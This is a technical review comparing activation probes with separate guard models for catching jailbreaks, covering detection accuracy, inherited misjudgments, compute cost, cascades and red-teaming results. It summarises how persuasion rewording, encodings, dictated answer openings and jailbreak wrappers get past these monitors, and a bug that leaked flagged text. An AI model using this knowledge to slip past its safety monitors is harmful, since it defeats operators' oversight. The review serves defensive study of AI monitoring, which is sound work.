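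Wang and colleagues didn't test a fine-tuned guard, so their results don't show whether guards catch more than probes on unseen datasets. They trained a simple text classifier that counts words and short phrases, and its accuracy was usually above 95% on new prompts from the training datasets. Vocabulary alone is enough to separate those datasets, so a probe's high score on them is little evidence that it detects anything more. They report no results for the word-counting classifier on unseen datasets. The prompted models they tested were good at catching harmful requests, but they didn't give those models the prompts that replace "bomb" with "bread" or the questions about killing processes, so the experiment doesn't show whether alarming words would mislead them.

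The hot chocolate example and the high false alarm rates in BELLS-O show that text classifiers can have the same fault. Fomin also tested two text classifiers fine-tuned to detect prompt injection. One caught 73.6% of jailbreaks but no plain harmful requests. The other caught nearly every attack but flagged 82.4% of harmless prompts. He and colleagues found that alarming biology terms misled a fine-tuned guard about as easily as they misled the team's probes.

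A dataset's style can also affect how well prompted models detect attacks. Waibl and colleagues used a version of a Mistral model to write some of their harmful prompts, and a small Mistral model detected them suspiciously well. After they had another model reword the 380 synthetic prompts, the Mistral detector's overall detection rate fell from 97% to 94%, while other systems' scores barely changed. If the whole drop came from the reworded prompts, the detection rate for those prompts fell by about nine points.

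A fair comparison would train a probe and a guard on the same public data and test both on collections that neither had seen. The closest example is the earlier comparison between WildGuard and ShieldHead, which is a trained head rather than a linear probe. Their average F1 scores differed by only about two points. The differences between Fomin's probe and Llama Guard were much larger, at roughly 30 points, but those two were trained on different data to detect different things.

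## Does a probe inherit the protected model's misjudgments?

A probe sometimes inherits the protected model's misjudgments. A model can represent a request as harmful in its activations and still answer it, so a probe can catch a request that the model fails to refuse. But an attack can also weaken that representation, which makes the request harder for the probe to detect. An overall miss rate doesn't show how often the probe and the model fail on the same attacks, because it combines attacks that the model would refuse with attacks that it would answer.

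What each detector does depends on what the protected model has computed and which part of it the probe reads:

| Situation | Activation probe | Separate guard model |
|---|---|---|
| The protected model represents the harm but answers | Can flag the request | Flags it if the guard recognizes the harm |
| The protected model decodes text that a smaller guard cannot | Can flag the decoded request | Misses it, or flags all text in that code |
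| The protected model does not represent the harm | Probably misses the request | Can still flag it |
| The protected model represents the harm, but the probe reads another feature | Misses the request, or flags harmless ones | Doesn't share the probe's error, but may have learned a shortcut of its own |

### When the model represents the harm but answers

Chat software adds fixed markers after a user's message to show the model where the message ends. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared activations at the last token of the message with those at the last marker in three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Activations at the last message token grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful, while those at the last marker grouped mainly by whether the model refused. Removing the markers lowered Llama 3 8B's refusal rate on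 plain harmful requests from 96.0% to 58.9%.

To check that harmfulness and refusal are separate signals, Zhao and colleagues asked the models whether a harmless request could cause harm while altering their activations. Adding the difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless requests tended to change the answer from "No" to "Certainly". Adding the corresponding difference for refusal usually left it at "No".

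A probe that reads the refusal signal would repeat the model's own decision, so it would miss the jailbreaks that work, which a probe that reads the harmfulness signal might catch. The refusal signal is still useful on plain harmful requests, because models refuse most of them. This may explain why Fomin's probe caught more of HarmBench when it read the activations just before the answer.

Zhao and colleagues built a detector called Latent Guard from the harmfulness signal. At each layer, it stores the average activations of 100 harmful prompts and of 100 harmless ones. It then compares a new prompt's activations with each average using cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, on a scale from −1 to 1.

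score = mean over layers of [cos(h, harmful average) − cos(h, harmless average)]

If the two similarities averaged 0.8 and 0.7, the score would be 0.1. Latent Guard flags any prompt with a positive score.

The table shows the share of jailbreaks that Latent Guard and Llama Guard 3 caught. Every jailbreak in it had already succeeded against the protected model.

| Protected model | Detector | Optimised suffixes | Persuasion | Templates |
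|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Latent Guard | 100.0% | 41.6% | 100.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | Llama Guard 3 | 100.0% | 0.0% | 76.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | Latent Guard | 91.0% | 65.0% | 100.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | Llama Guard 3 | 99.2% | 6.8% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2 7B | Latent Guard | 100.0% | 75.0% | 53.5% |
| Qwen2 7B | Llama Guard 3 | 97.8% | 17.8% | 91.4% |

Latent Guard caught more harmful prompts than Llama Guard in six of the nine comparisons and tied in one. It did much worse on template jailbreaks against Qwen2, so a probe that reads the model's harmfulness signal can still miss jailbreaks. Zhao and colleagues didn't set the two detectors to the same false alarm rate. The only harmless prompts in this comparison are ones that the protected model had wrongly refused. Latent Guard flagged between 0% and 21.5% of them, and Llama Guard flagged between 15.6% and 50%.

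A model with its refusals removed is the extreme case. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) studied public models whose weights had been edited to remove the activation pattern behind refusal. In each of four model families, Llorente-Saguer fitted one linear probe to the ordinary chat model and another to the edited version, using 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. The AUROC of the two probes differed by at most 0.003. Probes on the base models, which had no chat or safety training, came within 0.013. These models therefore separate harmful from harmless requests whether or not they refuse the harmful ones.

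This result is limited evidence about jailbreaks because editing the weights leaves the prompt unchanged, whereas most jailbreaks change the prompt and so may also change the harmfulness signal. Llorente-Saguer tested only plain English requests, mostly on models with about a billion parameters.

On the same prompts, two of three guard models beat the probes. With 1% of harmless prompts flagged, the probes caught 79.7% of harmful ones on average, compared with 93.2% for Llama Guard 3, 99.6% for WildGuard and 30.4% for Google's ShieldGemma. Latent Guard caught 57.6%. It had outscored Llama Guard 3 on most of the successful jailbreaks but scored clearly lower on plain requests. Fomin's probe showed the same pattern against Llama Guard 3.

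### Attacks on the start of the answer

Some attacks leave the user's request unchanged and dictate the first words of the model's answer, so that the model continues from them instead of refusing. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (Mitra, 2026) reported two results about these attacks, but Mitra has since added a note that errors in the evaluation code leave both unsupported. The first was that the attacks got past defences that read activations before the answer begins. The second was that a probe on the first few tokens of the answer stopped nearly all of the attacks.

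According to the note, only the paper's theoretical argument stands. It says that a defence that acts when the activations at some layer look unlike those of harmless text can't stop an attack that makes them look harmless. That is true almost by definition, and it doesn't show that dictating the first words makes the activations look harmless.

A probe that reads activations at the end of the user's message can't inherit a misjudgment caused by words added after the message, because activations depend only on the text so far. Kwon (2026) tested an attack of this kind in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*. Under the attack, a small Qwen model answered 97 of 100 harmful prompts, all of which it had refused without the attack. A probe at the end of the message gave those 97 prompts an average score of 0.975, compared with 0.055 for harmless prompts. Across four small models, the average score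 for answered prompts was between 0.91 and 0.98.

The two papers disagree partly because they define the end of the prompt differently. Kwon reads activations from before the dictated words, while Mitra measured some from after them, where the attack can change the result. An operator who wants the protection Kwon describes needs to run the probe on the user's message itself, not just on the last token before the model starts to write.

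As Kwon points out, a guard model that checks only the user's message has the same protection. Both detectors still have to recognize that a request is harmful, and Kwon's probe did so reliably only on prompts phrased like its training data. XSTest is a collection of harmful requests and harmless ones that sound harmful. The probe's average score fell to 0.49 on the harmful prompts, and it flagged 12% of the harmless ones.

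With Mitra's results withdrawn, it's unclear how much a probe gains against these attacks by also reading the answer. Two findings suggest that reading only the answer would be risky. When Kwon dictated a completely harmless opening, the activations at the start of the answer looked even less harmful than under the attack, although the request was still harmful. A probe's reading at that point reflects the words there. The second finding comes from a small model with weakened refusals. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) plots this model's activations for 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, and the two groups are clearly separate before the answer. After 128 tokens, the activations for the successful jailbreaks had moved towards the harmless group, but so had those for several prompts that the model refused.

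Operators still need to check answers, because some requests look harmless until the model puts their pieces together. A probe trained on whole exchanges, like Anthropic's, may also learn to recognize harmful answers. Neither Kwon nor the drift study tested such a probe against jailbreaks that dictate how the answer begins.

### When the model does not represent the harm

A probe can't detect a request that the protected model fails to decode, but such a request does little damage. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), none of the models could read a simple letter-substitution cipher, so the attack had no effect. Llama-3.1-8B couldn't read Base64 either, but two larger Qwen models could, and about a fifth of their answers to encoded harmful prompts were at least somewhat harmful.

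A probe usually works on encoded text once the model has learned to read the code, as in the cipher tests by He and colleagues. In *Trojan-Speak* (2026), probes trained only on ordinary text reached an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.99 on encoded text after the model had learned to decode it.

A smaller guard that can't read an encoded prompt may let through a harmful request that the protected model can still answer. Llama Guard missed most of the Base64 prompts in the test by Yang and colleagues. An operator could train the guard to flag anything it can't read, but that would also block harmless encoded text. A guard that checks the protected model's answer may catch the harm if the answer is in plain language, but it can't read an encoded answer.

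Persuasion is a harder problem for probes because the model can read every word and still represent the request as harmless. Zhao and colleagues tested harmful requests that a language model had rephrased with persuasion techniques. Some had negative harmfulness scores, whereas other successful jailbreaks often reduced the refusal signal but left the harmfulness score high. The negative scores are the clearest evidence that a probe can inherit a misjudgment. Latent Guard missed between 25% and 58% of the successful persuasion attacks, depending on the protected model.

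However, Llama Guard 3 missed 82% to 100% of the same attacks. A separate guard avoids the protected model's errors only if it classifies the request differently, and here it was even easier to mislead. This may be because persuasive wording makes a request look legitimate to language models in general, or because Llama Guard's training data had few such requests. The comparison can't distinguish between these explanations.

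A low probe score doesn't prove that the model failed to represent the harm, because the information may be somewhere the probe doesn't read. Asking the model directly is a useful check. When asked, Gemini 2.5 Flash recognized many of the narratives that the probe on its activations missed. But the question changes what the model computes, so a correct answer doesn't show that the model would have made the same distinction without being asked.

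### When the probe reads something else

Researchers often use the AdvBench and Alpaca datasets to train probes. Llorente-Saguer noticed that every harmful prompt in AdvBench ends with a full stop, while almost none of the harmless prompts in Alpaca do. A rule based only on the final punctuation would separate the two sets of prompts with an AUROC above 0.99. Llorente-Saguer removed the punctuation before training, but datasets can differ in many less obvious ways.

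*The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) tested whether probes can tell a harmful request from a legitimate one on the same subject. For example, a user might ask for help analysing a malicious program during an authorized investigation, or for help deploying it without permission. The two requests share much of their vocabulary, but a detector should flag only the second.

Schwarz built a difference-of-means probe for each of five models, using 100 AdvBench prompts and 100 Alpaca prompts, and set each probe's threshold to catch about 95% of other AdvBench prompts. On new AdvBench prompts and the harmless half of XSTest, the probes had an AUROC of 0.996 to 0.999 and flagged at most 1.2% of the harmless prompts. On 70 matched pairs of harmful and legitimate requests, AUROC fell to between 0.701 and 0.860. At the same thresholds, the probes still caught nearly all the harmful requests but also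 flagged 69% to 99% of the legitimate ones.

In 58 to 65 of the 70 pairs, depending on the model, the probes scored the harmful request higher than its legitimate partner. But an operator needs one threshold for all subjects. Suppose the harmful and legitimate requests score 9 and 7 in one pair, and 5 and 3 in another. Any threshold low enough to catch the harmful request at 5 also flags the legitimate one at 7. When Schwarz chose new thresholds using other matched pairs, the average of the miss rate and the false alarm rate was still 23% to 33%.

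Other ways of training a detector changed the kind of error. All the detectors in this table used thresholds chosen without the matched pairs:

| Detector | Harmful requests flagged | Matched legitimate requests flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Difference-of-means probes, five models | 94–100% | 69–99% |
| Three other classifiers on the same activations | 20–67% | 0–21% |
| Probes trained on a more varied set, three models | 87–97% | 13–26% |
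| Word-based text classifiers | 73–79% | 66–80% |

The more varied training set, with about 3,000 requests in 43 categories, gave the best balance. But on three other collections of matched pairs, probes trained on it caught only 56% to 91% of harmful requests. These probes also used different activations and combined them differently, so the training data may not fully explain the better balance.

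The word-based classifiers have the same fault, so it isn't specific to activations. They were trained on the same AdvBench and Alpaca prompts as the difference-of-means probes, and had an AUROC of 0.976 to 0.987 on the broad test but only 0.535 to 0.567, close to chance, on the matched pairs. Vocabulary is enough to do well on the broad test, as it was on the datasets that Wang and colleagues used.

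Training on matched pairs recovers most of the distinction. On the three models Schwarz tested this way, classifiers on the activations reached an AUROC of 0.980 to 0.995 on held-out pairs. After training on the 70 pairs, they reached 0.930 to 0.982 on two other collections. The activations therefore contain information that separates the requests, but the original probes did not use it.

That information may come partly from wording. Word-based classifiers trained on matched pairs also did well, with an AUROC of about 0.955, and adding the activations to the text features didn't measurably improve the result. Language models wrote the requests and may have worded the harmful and legitimate versions differently. When shown both requests in a pair, Qwen 2.5 32B correctly identified the harmful one in both orders for 144 of 151 pairs. But choosing between two requests is easier than judging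 one alone, and the probe on the same model had ranked the harmful request above the legitimate one in 65 of the 70 pairs. So this isn't strong evidence that the model makes a distinction that its probe misses.

Schwarz coined the term "Entanglement Wall" for probes that met conditions set in advance, including a large fall in AUROC and errors that persisted when the threshold changed. Three of the five probes met all the conditions, and the evidence for the other two was mixed. Schwarz labelled the pairs without a second human reviewer, although an automated judge agreed with 94.2% of the labels. The requests were all in English. None used a jailbreak, so the study is evidence about which feature a probe detects but not about how well it handles disguised requests.

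Probes can make the same mistake within a single answer. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), a harmfulness probe gave its highest scores to the word "bomb" in a harmless dessert recipe. Wang and colleagues found probes that similarly relied on alarming words.

### Guards inherit errors too

A guard model computes its verdict from its own activations, so it can fail in the same ways as a probe. Its base model may not recognize a disguised harmful request, or fine-tuning may have taught it to react to a subject or format. Its activations can also contain information that its verdict doesn't use, which may be one reason SIREN outscored Qwen3Guard when reading Qwen3Guard's own layers.

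Schwarz didn't test any fine-tuned guards on the matched pairs, but cites work by Sadhu and colleagues on regulatory compliance. In that work, both probes and guard models often detected broad signs of a violation but failed to apply a given rule to the specific case. The task is different, but the result gives no reason to assume that guards would handle the matched pairs well.

Labels are another source of inherited errors. If most of the Qwen models that voted on Qwen3Guard's training labels misclassified a persuasive request as safe, Qwen3Guard would have learned the same error. Anthropic's probe was trained on a guard model's labels, so it could inherit that guard's mistakes as well as those of the model whose activations it reads.

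The detectors differ mainly because attackers keep trying prompts until the protected model answers, which selects for prompts that exploit that model's mistakes. Those mistakes may carry over into the activations the probe reads, whereas a guard misses the same prompts only where it makes similar mistakes. Such overlap should be more likely for a guard built from the protected model, like Llama Guard 4. The measured correlation between probe and guard scores, covered in a later section, can't alone establish whether the probe inherits the model's mistakes, because it doesn't show whether the protected model answers the prompts that both detectors miss.

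### Miss rates among attacks that succeed

To find out, a researcher could run unseen attacks on the protected model with no detector in place and record which ones get a harmful answer. The researcher would then set the probe and the guard to the same false alarm rate and calculate each one's miss rate separately for the attacks that succeeded and those that failed.

The numbers in this table are invented to show how the results could look for 1,000 attacks:

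| Invented example | Missed among 200 successful attacks | Missed among 800 failed attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | 100 (50%) | 60 (7.5%) |
| Guard model | 60 (30%) | 140 (17.5%) |

The probe does better on the usual measure, missing 16% of all attacks compared with the guard's 20%, but it lets through more attacks that obtain harmful content (100, compared with 60). The guard's extra misses are attacks that the protected model refuses anyway.

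For an operator, the column of successful attacks matters most. A researcher testing whether the probe inherits the model's errors would also compare the two columns. Both detectors have higher miss rates on the successful attacks in this example, possibly just because those attacks are harder to recognize. But the probe's miss rate rises by 42.5 percentage points and the guard's by only 12.5, as would be expected if the probe inherited the model's errors.

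Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, ran part of this test on real attacks. They put 100 harmful requests into jailbreak wrappers from five families and gave them to Llama-3.1-8B, and the wrappers raised the number of harmful answers from 5 to 27. The detector they tested also reads the model's internal computation, but it isn't a linear probe. It inserts a few trained vectors before the user's message, measures the model's attention to them, and passes the measurements to a small classifier trained to recognize harmful prompts.

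At a threshold that flagged 5.7% of harmless prompts, the detector blocked 31 of the 73 failed attacks (42.5%) but only 4 of the 27 successful ones (14.8%). A successful attack scored higher than a failed one only 22% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The difference is large for such a small sample, and it persisted with two other protected models, other attack families and a second judge of the answers. Other internal measurements, including one based on the model's tendency to refuse, also ranked successful attacks below failed ones.

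Even so, the detector blocked more than twice as many successful attacks as random blocking would have at the same false alarm rate. But most of the attacks it stopped would have failed anyway.

Kwon's experiments give some evidence that an ordinary linear probe inherits the model's misjudgments. At full strength, the dictated openings worked on nearly every prompt, so the probe's scores couldn't predict which ones the model would answer. When Kwon weakened the attack, the model refused 41 of 70 prompts and answered 29. The probe scored a refused prompt higher than an answered one 63% to 72% of the time, depending on the layer.

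One would expect this pattern if models tend to refuse the requests they represent most strongly as harmful. But the successful prompts may also be harder for a guard to recognize, so the pattern doesn't prove that activations are the problem. Luo and colleagues give no such miss rates for a guard. They used Llama Guard 3 to decide which answers were harmful, so a test of that guard would need a different judge.

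Their last experiment suggests a possible remedy, which is to train a classifier on the same activations to predict which attacks will succeed instead of which prompts are harmful. This classifier ranked a successful attack above a failed one 93% of the time on new requests, and 87.5% of the time when its training data left out the wrapper family. On WildJailbreak, a different collection, that fell to 72.5%, compared with 65.1% for a classifier that used only words. The activations contain some information about which attacks will work, but a probe trained only to recognize harmful prompts may not use it.

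## What does each detector cost in computing and delay?

A linear probe adds negligible computation once the protected model has processed a text. A separate guard model has to process the text again, which can add from under 1% to about 100% of the protected model's computation, depending on the guard's size. These estimates exclude training, false alarms and the probe's need for access to the protected model's activations.

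### Operations per token

A linear probe computes a weighted sum, which takes two operations per weight. A probe that reads L layers, each with d activations per token, has L × d weights and needs 2Ld operations per token.

A language model's layers also consist mostly of weighted sums. Each of a guard's N parameters is used in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, so the guard performs about 2N operations per token. This estimate leaves out the work of comparing each token with earlier ones, which grows with the length of the text, so 2N is too low for long prompts. A linear probe needs the same amount of computation per token at any length.

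Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on all layers of Google's open 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model needs 2 × 46 × 4,096, or about 377,000, operations per token, while the 4-billion-parameter version used as a guard needs about 8 billion.

The probe's figure uses the wrong dimensions. Gemma 3 27B has 62 layers and a width of 5,376, according to *Gemma explained* (Ji, 2025), a post on Google's developer blog. The layer count of 46 may come from the previous generation, since *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025) lists 46 layers for Gemma 2 27B. With the right dimensions, the probe needs about 667,000 operations (2 × 62 × 5,376).

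The guard's figure is a little high. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) lists 3.2 billion parameters for the 4-billion-parameter model outside its image encoder and its embedding table, where the model looks up entries instead of multiplying when it reads text. That gives 6.4 billion operations per token. The two corrections reduce the guard's computation from about 21,000 times the probe's to about 9,600 times. Gemma 3 27B needs about 51 billion operations per token, so the probe adds roughly 0.0013% and the guard 12.5%.

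More elaborate probes also take little computation. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected would take about 1.1 million operations per token on a layer as wide as Gemma's. Nearly all of those operations are in the probe's small network, which has 100 units per layer.

A guard also takes up memory. Gemma 3 4B needs 8 GB for its weights at standard precision, or 12.7 GB in total with a cache for a 32,768-token text. The all-layer probe's 333,000 weights would fit in less than a megabyte.

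### Reported overheads

Sharma and colleagues report that their input and output classifiers, fine-tuned from Claude 3.5 Haiku, added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the protected model. In a 2025 study, Cunningham and colleagues put the increase at about 25% for Claude 3.5 Haiku guarding Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic's first exchange classifier used about 50% more compute than the pair of classifiers it replaced, because a Haiku-sized model checked the answers instead of a smaller one.

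The 2025 study also lists the costs it assumed for each of its detectors:

| Detector | Extra computation, as a share of the protected model's |
|---|---|
| Separate guards, smallest to largest | 0.6%, 2%, 9% and 25% |
| Probe averaging all tokens | 0.1% (illustrative) |
| Probe with a running average | 0.1% (illustrative) |
| Probe at the end of an added question | 3% |
| One retrained layer | 4.25% (illustrative) |

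Cunningham and colleagues couldn't publish the actual overhead because it depends on confidential details of the Claude model. Their figure of 0.1% for a simple probe looks like a conservative estimate, since even a probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B would add far less.

The probe with an added question needs more computation because the question passes through the whole protected model. A 30-token question would add 3% to a 1,000-token prompt but 30% to a 100-token one. The retrained layer uses the same added question and also requires running a separate copy of the last layer. The remaining 1.25% would be one layer's share of the computation in an 80-layer model, although the study doesn't break the figure down.

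If the 4.25% figure is about right, the retrained layer performed as well as the largest separate guard with about a sixth of the computing. The saving would be smaller for a service with mostly short prompts.

### What "10,000 times cheaper" includes

Kramár and colleagues say that a prompted language model costs over 10,000 times as much as their probes. They count only the probe's own computation, because Gemini has to produce the activations anyway to answer. For the prompted model, they count the API price of processing the prompt but not of any reasoning the model writes before its verdict, so they underestimate its cost.

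They don't break down the probe's compute, but the ratio is plausible because the Gemma example gives a ratio of nearly 10,000 with a small guard.

The ratio holds only when the protected model is processing the text anyway. An operator who wanted to check a year of stored conversations with a new probe, but hadn't saved the activations, would have to run the protected model on every conversation again. With Gemma 3 27B, that would take about eight times as much computation as running the 4-billion-parameter guard.

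### The cost of a cascade

In a cascade, a cheap detector screens everything and passes suspicious items to a costlier one. If the first detector costs C1 per item, the second costs C2, and the first passes on a fraction f of traffic, the average cost is

C = C1 + f · C2

Harmful requests are so rare that f nearly equals the first detector's false alarm rate. Lowering that detector's threshold lets fewer attacks through but raises f.

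Anthropic's first cascade used two guard models. The smaller guard used about a third as much compute as the larger and passed about 10% of traffic on to it. If the larger guard uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the cascade uses an average of 0.333 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.433 units. The smaller guard accounts for 0.333 / 0.433, or 77%, of that total, which matches the share Cunningham and colleagues report.

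The formula fits their total saving less well. They say the new second-stage guard alone used a third of the compute of the earlier exchange classifier. Using it in this cascade should have cut compute by a factor of 3 / 0.433, or about 6.9, but they report 5.4. The inputs are rounded, and the formula leaves some things out. For example, it assumes that the exchanges passed to the second stage are of average length. If they are twice as long, that stage uses twice as much compute.

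Because C1 is a third of C2, the cascade uses at least a third as much compute as running the second guard on everything, whatever the threshold. A probe removes that limit because its C1 is close to zero. In Anthropic's later system, a probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to a guard fine-tuned from the same model as before, so the system should use about 0.055 units of compute. That is 7.9 times less than 0.433, which is consistent with the roughly eightfold reduction Cunningham and colleagues report.

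The later system's reported overhead is 3.5% of the input and output classifiers' overhead. If those classifiers still added about 24% to the protected model's compute, the later system would add a little under 1%. This is a rough estimate because the systems guarded different Claude models.

Google DeepMind's figures are harder to reconcile. Kramár and colleagues say that a cascade of their probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash uses about a fiftieth as much computing as Flash alone. They say in one place that the probe passes 8% of prompts to Flash, and in another about 3%. If the probe used almost no computing and all prompts were the same length, the cascade would use about a twelfth as much computing as Flash at 8%, and about a thirty-third at 3%. The reported figure may be lower because the prompts passed to Flash were shorter than average, since some of the test prompts had around a million tokens.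 By any of these figures, the cascade uses much less computing than Flash alone.

### What the user has to wait for

A detector can require a lot of computation without causing any delay if it runs at the same time as the protected model. For example, a small guard can read the prompt on separate hardware while the protected model reads it. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the guard has slightly more text to read because of its instructions, but it is so much smaller than the protected model that it needn't delay the first word of the answer.

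A probe on the prompt can run as soon as the protected model has processed the last token. A probe or retrained layer that relies on an added question has to wait for the protected model to process that question too, so it can cause a longer delay than a separate guard that uses more computation. A cascade delays only the prompts that it passes on to its second detector.

When the model streams its answer to the user, a probe can check the answer as the model generates it. A separate guard can't start processing a token until the protected model has produced it, so the guard's result arrives at least one forward pass (one run through the guard's layers) later.

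The operator must either hold text back until the guard has checked it or show it immediately. If a guard checks batches of 50 tokens, holding them back makes the answer appear in bursts. Showing them immediately could let a user read 50 harmful tokens, plus any that the model generates during the check.

Bugs in the surrounding software can have the same effect. During red-teaming of the first constitutional classifiers, an implementation error let participants receive up to 128 tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. Sharma and colleagues say that one report first looked like a universal jailbreak (a method that works on most harmful requests in a domain) but depended on this error.

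Averaging can also delay a probe's response to harm. In the earlier example of a 16-token window, the average rose above zero only after six high-scoring tokens, and by then the user may have seen several harmful words.

Checking an answer repeatedly is practical only if the guard caches its earlier computation. Suppose a guard checks a 1,000-token prompt, then a 500-token answer in ten batches. It processes 1,500 tokens in total with a cache, but 13,750 if it has to reread the whole conversation for every batch.

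Some probes seem to need a similar cache. An attention probe averages the token scores using learned weights, so every new token changes the share of all the earlier ones. But Kramár and colleagues show that the average can be updated from two stored numbers:

new average = old average + β × (new score − old average)

Here β is the new token's share of the total weight so far. If the earlier tokens have a total weight of 3 and an average score of −2, a new token with a weight of 1 and a score of 4 has β = 0.25 and raises the average to −0.5. The probe needs to store only the average and the total weight for each head.

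### Training and false alarms

To train a probe, a developer first has to run the protected model on every training example. The developer can save the activations or recompute them each time. Kramár and colleagues recommend saving them for single-layer probes, because it makes trying new designs much faster. Saving them for Anthropic's all-layer probe takes far more storage, and its developers recommend computing them during training instead. At two bytes per number, the activations for a million tokens in Gemma 3 27B would take up about 11 GB for one layer and 667 GB for all 62.

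Training a probe takes much more computing when the prompts are long. Kramár and colleagues trained one attention probe on prompts of up to a million tokens. The activations didn't fit in their processors' memory, so they had to load the data in pieces, and training took 22 times as much computing as on short prompts.

An attention probe trained only on short prompts missed 87.9% of attacks in long prompts, and training it on long prompts cut that to 1.3%. A better design made this extra training largely unnecessary. The selected probe, trained only on short prompts, missed 3.0% of attacks in long prompts, with almost the same false alarm rate on long harmless prompts.

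A developer may have to refit a probe after changing the protected model. A company that serves several models also needs a separate probe for each, but can use one guard model for all of them.

Computing budgets don't account for harmless queries refused because of false alarms. The first constitutional classifiers raised the refusal rate on Claude traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or 3,800 extra refusals per million queries. In a cascade, a false alarm by the first detector triggers a second check, and the query is refused only if the final verdict is also wrong.

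The cascade with a probe used the least computation of Anthropic's systems, one-eighth as much as the earlier cascade of two guards, but it refused more queries. Cunningham and colleagues report that it refused 0.050% of production queries, compared with 0.036% for the earlier cascade, or about 140 more per million. The systems protected different models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the probe.

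### Who can use a probe

A company that builds a product on a closed API can't access the model's activations, so it can't run a probe on that model, though it can still run a guard model with its own rules about what to block. If the provider runs a probe, the provider decides what it detects and where to set the threshold.

The company could run an open model on the same text and apply a probe to that model's activations. It would then have to run the full open model, so the probe would need about as much computation as a guard of the same size. It would also lose a probe's main theoretical advantage, which is access to whatever the protected model has decoded.

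## Do a probe and a guard work better together, and do they withstand red-teaming?

An operator who can read the protected model's activations can run both detectors. In Anthropic's tests, a probe and a guard together let through fewer attacks than either did alone. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking a system that combines the two and found one serious weakness. But none of Anthropic's campaigns tested a probe on its own, so they can't show how much of the system's resistance comes from the probe.

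### Why averaging needs different errors

Suppose a probe gives an attack a logit of −1, a guard gives it 3, and the threshold is 0. The probe alone would miss the attack, but the average is 1, so the pair catches it. If both detectors give it −1, the average is also −1, so adding the second detector doesn't help. Averaging can also miss an attack that one detector would have caught, for example when the probe gives it 1 and the guard gives it −3.

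Whether the pair does better overall depends on how closely the errors are related. If each score is the correct value plus a random error of typical size s, and the errors have a correlation of r, the typical error of the average is

s × √((1 + r) / 2)

If the detectors always make the same errors, r is 1 and the average is no better than either score. The error falls by only 5% when r = 0.8, and by 29% when the errors are unrelated (r = 0). Smaller errors reduce the overlap between the scores of harmful and harmless texts, so the operator can catch more attacks at the same false alarm rate. The formula assumes that the two detectors are equally accurate. If one is much weaker, the average can be worse than the better detector alone, unless the better one gets more weight.

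### Anthropic's evidence for pairing them

Cunningham and colleagues combined their detectors in pairs, using a weighted average of the logits:

combined score = α × first score + (1 − α) × second score

The pairs were tested on the same 7,000 or so red-team exchanges as the single detectors, and each pair was set to flag 0.1% of WildChat. The probe paired with the Haiku 4.5 guard had the lowest attack success rate, well below that of either alone. Pairing the Haiku guard with the smaller guard helped only a little, although that pair takes more computing.

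The researchers chose α for each pair by minimizing the attack success rate on the test attacks themselves, so the reported results are somewhat too good. The effect is probably small because α was the only number tuned, every pair had the same advantage, and equal weights did nearly as well as the best weights when the probe was combined with the Haiku guard.

To explain the gain, Cunningham and colleagues ranked the exchanges by each detector's score and compared the rankings using Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The probe's ranking correlated less with the Haiku guard's than the smaller guard's ranking did. This finding is weaker than the claim in *Activation Monitoring* that probes and text classifiers make unrelated errors.

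Adding the probe reduced the attack success rate, which is better evidence that it complements the guard than a low correlation between their scores. Random noise in the probe's scores would also lower the correlation, but it wouldn't reduce the attack success rate. A high correlation between two guards doesn't prove that they share errors, since two accurate detectors should agree about which exchanges are most harmful.

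But the probe may have been the better addition partly because it missed fewer attacks than the smaller guard did. Both guards were also fine-tuned from Anthropic models on the same data. A second guard that was as accurate as the probe and built from another developer's model might have added just as much, but Cunningham and colleagues didn't test one.

### Cascades that beat their second stage

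Averaging the scores of every exchange means running the guard on everything, which a cascade avoids.

In the 2025 study, Cunningham and colleagues compared different first stages, with the fully fine-tuned large model as the second stage. The running-average probe and the single retrained layer worked best, cutting computation more than tenfold with no significant loss of accuracy. When the whole cascade had to use less than 5% of the large classifier's computation, the probe was the best first stage.

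Some of these cascades slightly outperformed the large classifier alone. This seems surprising because they block a prompt only if both stages flag it, so adding a first stage cannot catch more attacks if the second stage's threshold stays the same. The researchers think the improvement is again because the two stages make different errors.

Suppose the large classifier alone would wrongly flag 1,000 of a million harmless prompts, and the first stage passes on 10% of harmless prompts and 99% of attacks. If the two stages' errors are unrelated, only about 100 of the 1,000 false alarms remain, while the first stage misses about 1% of the attacks. The operator can then lower the second stage's threshold and catch more attacks than before. If both stages tend to flag the same harmless prompts, nearly all 1,000 false alarms remain, and the cascade catches fewer attacks than the large classifier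 alone.

Cunningham and colleagues suggested two improvements to this design. The first stage's score could count towards the final verdict, or the first stage could decide the clearly harmful and clearly harmless cases itself and pass on only the doubtful ones.

Kramár and colleagues tested the second idea with a probe and Gemini. Their cascade has two thresholds. If these were 0.2 and 0.9, for example, it would allow any prompt that the probe scores below 0.2, flag any above 0.9 and send the rest to Gemini. The best version with Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower weighted error than Flash alone and sent Flash fewer than 10% of the prompts. Sending more prompts to Flash increased the error, which suggests that the probe was right about some clear cases that Flash got wrong.

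However, the confidence intervals overlap here too, so the results support the claim that the cascade roughly matches Flash with much less compute, but not that it is more accurate. Kramár and colleagues also used the test data to find the best point on each curve, though they argue this matters little because only one setting varied.

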